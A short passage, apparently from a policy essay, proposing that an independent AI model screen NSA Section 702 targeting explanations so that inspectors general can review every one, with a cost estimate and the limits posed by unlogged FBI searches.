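AI could also help supervise the agencies. NSA analysts write an explanation for every Section 702 target, and there were roughly 350,000 targets in 2025. If each explanation ran to 200 words, a model could read them all for about $1,400, on the assumptions used earlier, and pass the weakest to a human reviewer. An inspector general could then check every explanation instead of only a sample, as now. The audit would require complete records and a model that the agency does not control. It could not have covered searches made with the FBI's unlogged search tool, for example, because there were no records of them.
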